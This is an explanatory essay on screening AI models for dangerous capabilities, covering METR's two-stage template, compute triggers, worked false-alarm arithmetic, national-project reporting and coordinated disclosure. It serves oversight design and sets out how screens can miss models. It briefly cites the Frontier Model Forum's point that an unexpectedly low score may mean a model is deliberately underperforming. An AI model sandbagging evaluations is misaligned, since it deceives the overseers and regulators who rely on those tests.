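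Under METR's template, a developer can skip full danger tests only while its models meet three conditions. First, they must score below chosen limits on every general benchmark in a list covering knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR suggests limits below the best results of early 2024. Second, the models must stay below "pre-hazard" thresholds on inexpensive tests related to particular dangers, which the developer sets well below the scores of experts and leading models. For example, on BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, experts averaged 38.4% and GPT-4o scored 20%. Third, the developer must not have specially trained the models on chemical or biological data. This condition covers models that, as *Frontier AI Auditing* warns, may be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores.

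METR leaves the limits blank for each company to fill in. It lists LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, as a possible pre-hazard test for automated AI research, so one policy can treat the score as a general measure and another can treat it as a sign of danger.

A model that exceeds any one limit goes on to full testing, which makes false alarms likely at the first stage. Suppose a developer uses eight benchmarks, and a harmless model has a 10% chance of exceeding each limit. If the chances are independent, the model exceeds at least one limit 57% of the time:

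1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57

Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure would be lower. METR accepts extra testing as the price of caution.

After the first full evaluation, the template requires another for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in training methods:

effective compute = training operations × efficiency of the training methods

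Efficiency here is relative to an older method. If a developer doubles the operations and makes its methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold, but a regulator counting only operations would see a doubling. The weakness is that developers have to estimate efficiency. A company that estimated the improvement at 1.9 times instead of 2 would get a total of 3.8 and could skip the test.

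The template also requires a full evaluation at least every six months, because better prompts, tools and further training can improve a model without a new training run. The six-month rule would often apply first. If a developer doubled its computing operations every year and its methods became twice as efficient every 16 months, effective compute would take about 14 months to rise fourfold. Six months may still be too long between evaluations of hacking ability. The length of cyber tasks that models can do would grow about 2.4-fold in that time if it doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026.

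METR's publication terms are less demanding than its testing rules. The developer publishes its scores on the cheap benchmarks with each release. It publishes a redacted report on the full evaluation within two weeks of approving the report or releasing the model commercially, whichever comes later. The public might therefore not learn of a dangerous ability until two weeks after the model goes on sale, or later if approval is slow. An outside auditor learns sooner, because the developer must notify the auditor when a model reaches either kind of threshold. The template doesn't require the developer to notify a regulator.

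A model that the company used only internally would never meet the condition of commercial release. The template partly covers this gap by having developers publish a description of any model, released or not, that exceeds a chosen score on a machine-learning engineering benchmark. For each dangerous ability, developers also publish in advance the scores below which they are confident that a model lacks it and the scores they would expect from a model that has it. Outsiders can then see when a model's scores fall between the two, where the benchmarks alone can't determine whether it has the ability.

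### A worked example

Suppose a regulator is responsible for 20 new models, of which 3 are dangerous. A general benchmark serves as the screen, and it sends 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones to the full test. The full test flags 90% of the dangerous models it examines and 10% of the harmless ones. Developers must report every model it flags. If the errors at the two stages are independent, the expected results are:

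full tests = 3 × 0.95 + 17 × 0.5 ≈ 11

dangerous models detected = 3 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 2.6

false alarms = 17 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.9

Without the screen, the regulator would need to run 20 full tests, and would detect 2.7 dangerous models and raise 1.7 false alarms. The screen therefore nearly halves testing and false alarms, but misses one extra dangerous model for about every 64 full tests it avoids.

That may be a bad trade-off if one missed model could help cause a pandemic. But the regulator could spend the savings on more computation and more skilled testers. If that raised the full test's detection rate from 90% to 95%, the two-stage design would detect as many dangerous models as giving every model the original full test.

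The assumption of independent errors matters more for false alarms than for detections. A harmless model with unusual general ability is more likely both to pass the screen and to look dangerous in the full test. If every harmless model that the full test would flag also passed the screen, there would still be 1.7 false alarms. Detections would stay between 2.55 and 2.7 however the errors were related.

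The 95% figure is more questionable. Small gains in general scores only weakly predict which new releases are dangerous, so a screen based on gains would probably miss more than 5% of dangerous models. A low fixed score threshold would do better, but only until most models passed it.

A saturated benchmark can make a screen useless or cause it to miss dangerous models, depending on how the rule uses the score. If the rule sets a fixed score that every new model exceeds, all 20 models go to the full test. The regulator loses the savings from screening but misses no additional dangerous models. If the rule instead requires a 5-point gain over the previous model, few models can trigger the full test. If only 20% do, whether or not they are dangerous, four models would get the full test, and it would detect about one in six of all dangerous models.

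| Screen | Full tests | Dangerous models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Working | 11 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Saturated, fixed score | 20 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Saturated, gain required | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Working, but one dangerous model is a specialist | 10.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In the last row's scenario, one of the three dangerous models has poor general scores because its developer trained it for a single field, so it has only a 10% chance of passing the screen. That model accounts for nearly all the lost detections. Under METR's condition about chemical and biological data, some such models would go directly to the full test, but the condition wouldn't cover a model built for hacking.

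A screen can compare each model with the current leaders instead of using fixed scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* does this by covering systems no more than a year behind the leaders. The number of systems covered therefore depends on the pace of progress. If progress slows, few systems exceed last year's best score because it is close to this year's. If progress speeds up, the one-year window covers a much wider range of abilities, and the number of full tests rises when testers are busiest.

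The Frontier Model Forum describes two exceptions to a simple cut-off based on general scores. A new type of ability, such as operating a computer, may justify full testing even if the model's general scores are low. An unexpectedly low score may also justify full testing, because the test that produced it may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately.

### Reporting inside a national project

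Two-stage designs for companies assume that a regulator or auditor is independent of the developer. In a single government-run project, the government would be both regulator and developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could make such a project safer, without arguing for or against creating one. It proposes that technical teams report to the project's leadership at fixed intervals (such as every quarter), whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list.

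For the compute trigger, Hastings-Woodhouse cites earlier company policies that required evaluations after a twofold increase in compute at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. At the pace assumed above, those increases would take about 7, 14 and 18 months, so a quarterly report would usually come first. The compute trigger would matter most if the project suddenly combined several companies' computers for one large training run.

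The list of abilities would also have to specify the tests. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share the results of safety tests but did not specify which ones to run. Until researchers develop better tests, the project should set its reporting thresholds very conservatively.

Those thresholds would also be well below the ones that require a pause. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses a similar pair, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as intolerable levels. If ability grows at a steady rate, the time between a report and a pause is

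lead time = doubling time × log₂(pause threshold / reporting threshold)

Suppose the project must report when a model can do 8-hour cyber tasks and pause when a model can do 32-hour ones. The pause threshold is two doublings higher, so at AISI's estimated pace the project would reach it about nine months after the reporting threshold.

A sudden jump, like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, would remove that margin. If the first success required a report and consistent success required a pause, Astra would have met both conditions in the same round of testing. A reporting threshold based on partial progress might have triggered a report earlier. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers are exploring partial-credit scores for this purpose.

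Hastings-Woodhouse would send the reports to the project's board, selected officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a risk-monitoring team. Urgent reports could use a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to national security threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also briefly pause a training run on their own authority, or take a safety disagreement to a review panel through a representative who would keep their identities secret.

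These arrangements would inform the leadership quickly, but they depend on the leadership to act. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that, without strong safeguards, the project's incentives would favour people with less cautious views of the risks. A public notice would make a bad result harder to ignore and would let software maintainers and hospitals prepare for the danger. If the project also published the number of capability reports it received each quarter, outsiders could at least ask why a rapidly improving project had reported nothing.

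The argument against public notice is stronger for a national project than for a company. A rival state that learned the project was close to a decisive advantage might respond with sabotage or military action, both of which Hastings-Woodhouse considers serious possibilities. But secrecy could also lead rivals to assume the worst. They would learn little about how the models worked from a limited notice that gave the number of reports and whether any had caused a pause.

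### Coordinated disclosure

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a system for private developers. It would inform the people who can reduce a danger before informing everyone else. They interviewed 66 experts and adapted the practice of security researchers, who first report software flaws privately so that maintainers have time to fix them.

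The system has three roles. Finders, who may be developers, outside testers, independent researchers or government evaluators, discover an ability and report it. A coordinator, preferably a government office, decides which reports are serious and passes those on to defenders. Defenders, who include government agencies, other AI companies and firms such as DNA suppliers, then respond. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

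Defenders get the time they need only if potential attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company finds partway through training that its model is much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, and the US cybersecurity agency confirms the result. Agencies and the company then use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later an adversary builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

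Claude Mythos Preview was close to this scenario, except that Anthropic chose the first defenders itself and announced the ability publicly, so attackers knew about it but couldn't use the model. The scenario's one-year delay now looks optimistic, because Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged Claude Mythos 5 by about five months on hacking tests.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that reports to the coordinator include all the dangerous-capability tests and their results, the planned safeguards, and the amount and location of the computing power used in training. A regulator needs this information to judge whether a low score reflects weak ability or poor elicitation, and whether other developers could soon train a similar model. Publishing the same report could help attackers use the model or find the computers that hold it. The reports would omit the model's design, training data and training techniques,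 because the coordinator doesn't need these details and thieves would want them.

The proposal includes penalties for inaccurate or missing reports, but it depends on a clear definition of a dangerous ability. Without one, companies may send too many reports to avoid punishment, or too few because they fear that the law won't protect what they share. Some abilities also have no obvious defender. Health agencies can respond to a biological danger, but no agency is clearly responsible for autonomous replication, so the coordinator might have to track it.

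### Secrecy and public accountability

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies agreed to be open with the public unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to its benefit. They also agreed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) applies this test to particular facts. For example, a company could tell the public that its security met its commitments while telling the government exactly which protections it used.

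Belfield also suggests that companies forecast, before training a model, how capable it will be and whether it will approach a risk threshold. Others could compare the forecast with the planned compute, data and training time, and later with the test results. The public version of the forecast would help people prepare and show which companies forecast badly, although it might also tell competitors when to expect a new model.

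Outside evaluators are an intermediate audience for disclosure, between the regulator and the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that these evaluators often get too little access, information and time for rigorous work. The paper proposes three levels of access, ranging from "black-box", where evaluators see only a model's answers and get minimal information, to "white-box", where they can examine its internals and get comprehensive information. If a public notice stated the level, readers could judge how much weight to give the outside evaluation.

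One way to divide the information is:

| Audience | What it would receive | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Full results, test methods, compute and safeguards | Check the finding and alert defenders |
| Outside evaluators | The model and the developer's test methods | Repeat or challenge the tests |
| Defenders | The systems at risk and the time they probably have | Fix flaws or improve screening |
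| Public | The threshold crossed, the date and who checked the result | Take general precautions and question the response |

Secrecy protects people most before a model's release, when a notice may be attackers' first sign that an ability exists. After release, attackers can test the model themselves, so there is less reason to withhold the general finding. Details of unfixed flaws should still stay private. But outsiders are also least likely to notice before release if a developer conceals a result or a regulator ignores one.

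The regulator may have its own reasons for secrecy. The NSA, which received the companies' cryptography findings, also breaks codes. There is no public evidence that it used the weaknesses, but a secret report could let such an agency exploit them while everyone else remained exposed. O'Brien and colleagues want an impartial coordinator, which is a reason to choose one outside the intelligence services.

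AISI argues that the public needs clear, evidence-based information about AI, and its trend reports show how fast some abilities are improving. But they don't show whether a particular developer reported a dangerous result on time. A rule could require the regulator to publish a short notice of each serious report within days and the remaining details by a fixed date. To keep anything secret after that date, the regulator would have to justify the delay to a court or a legislative committee.
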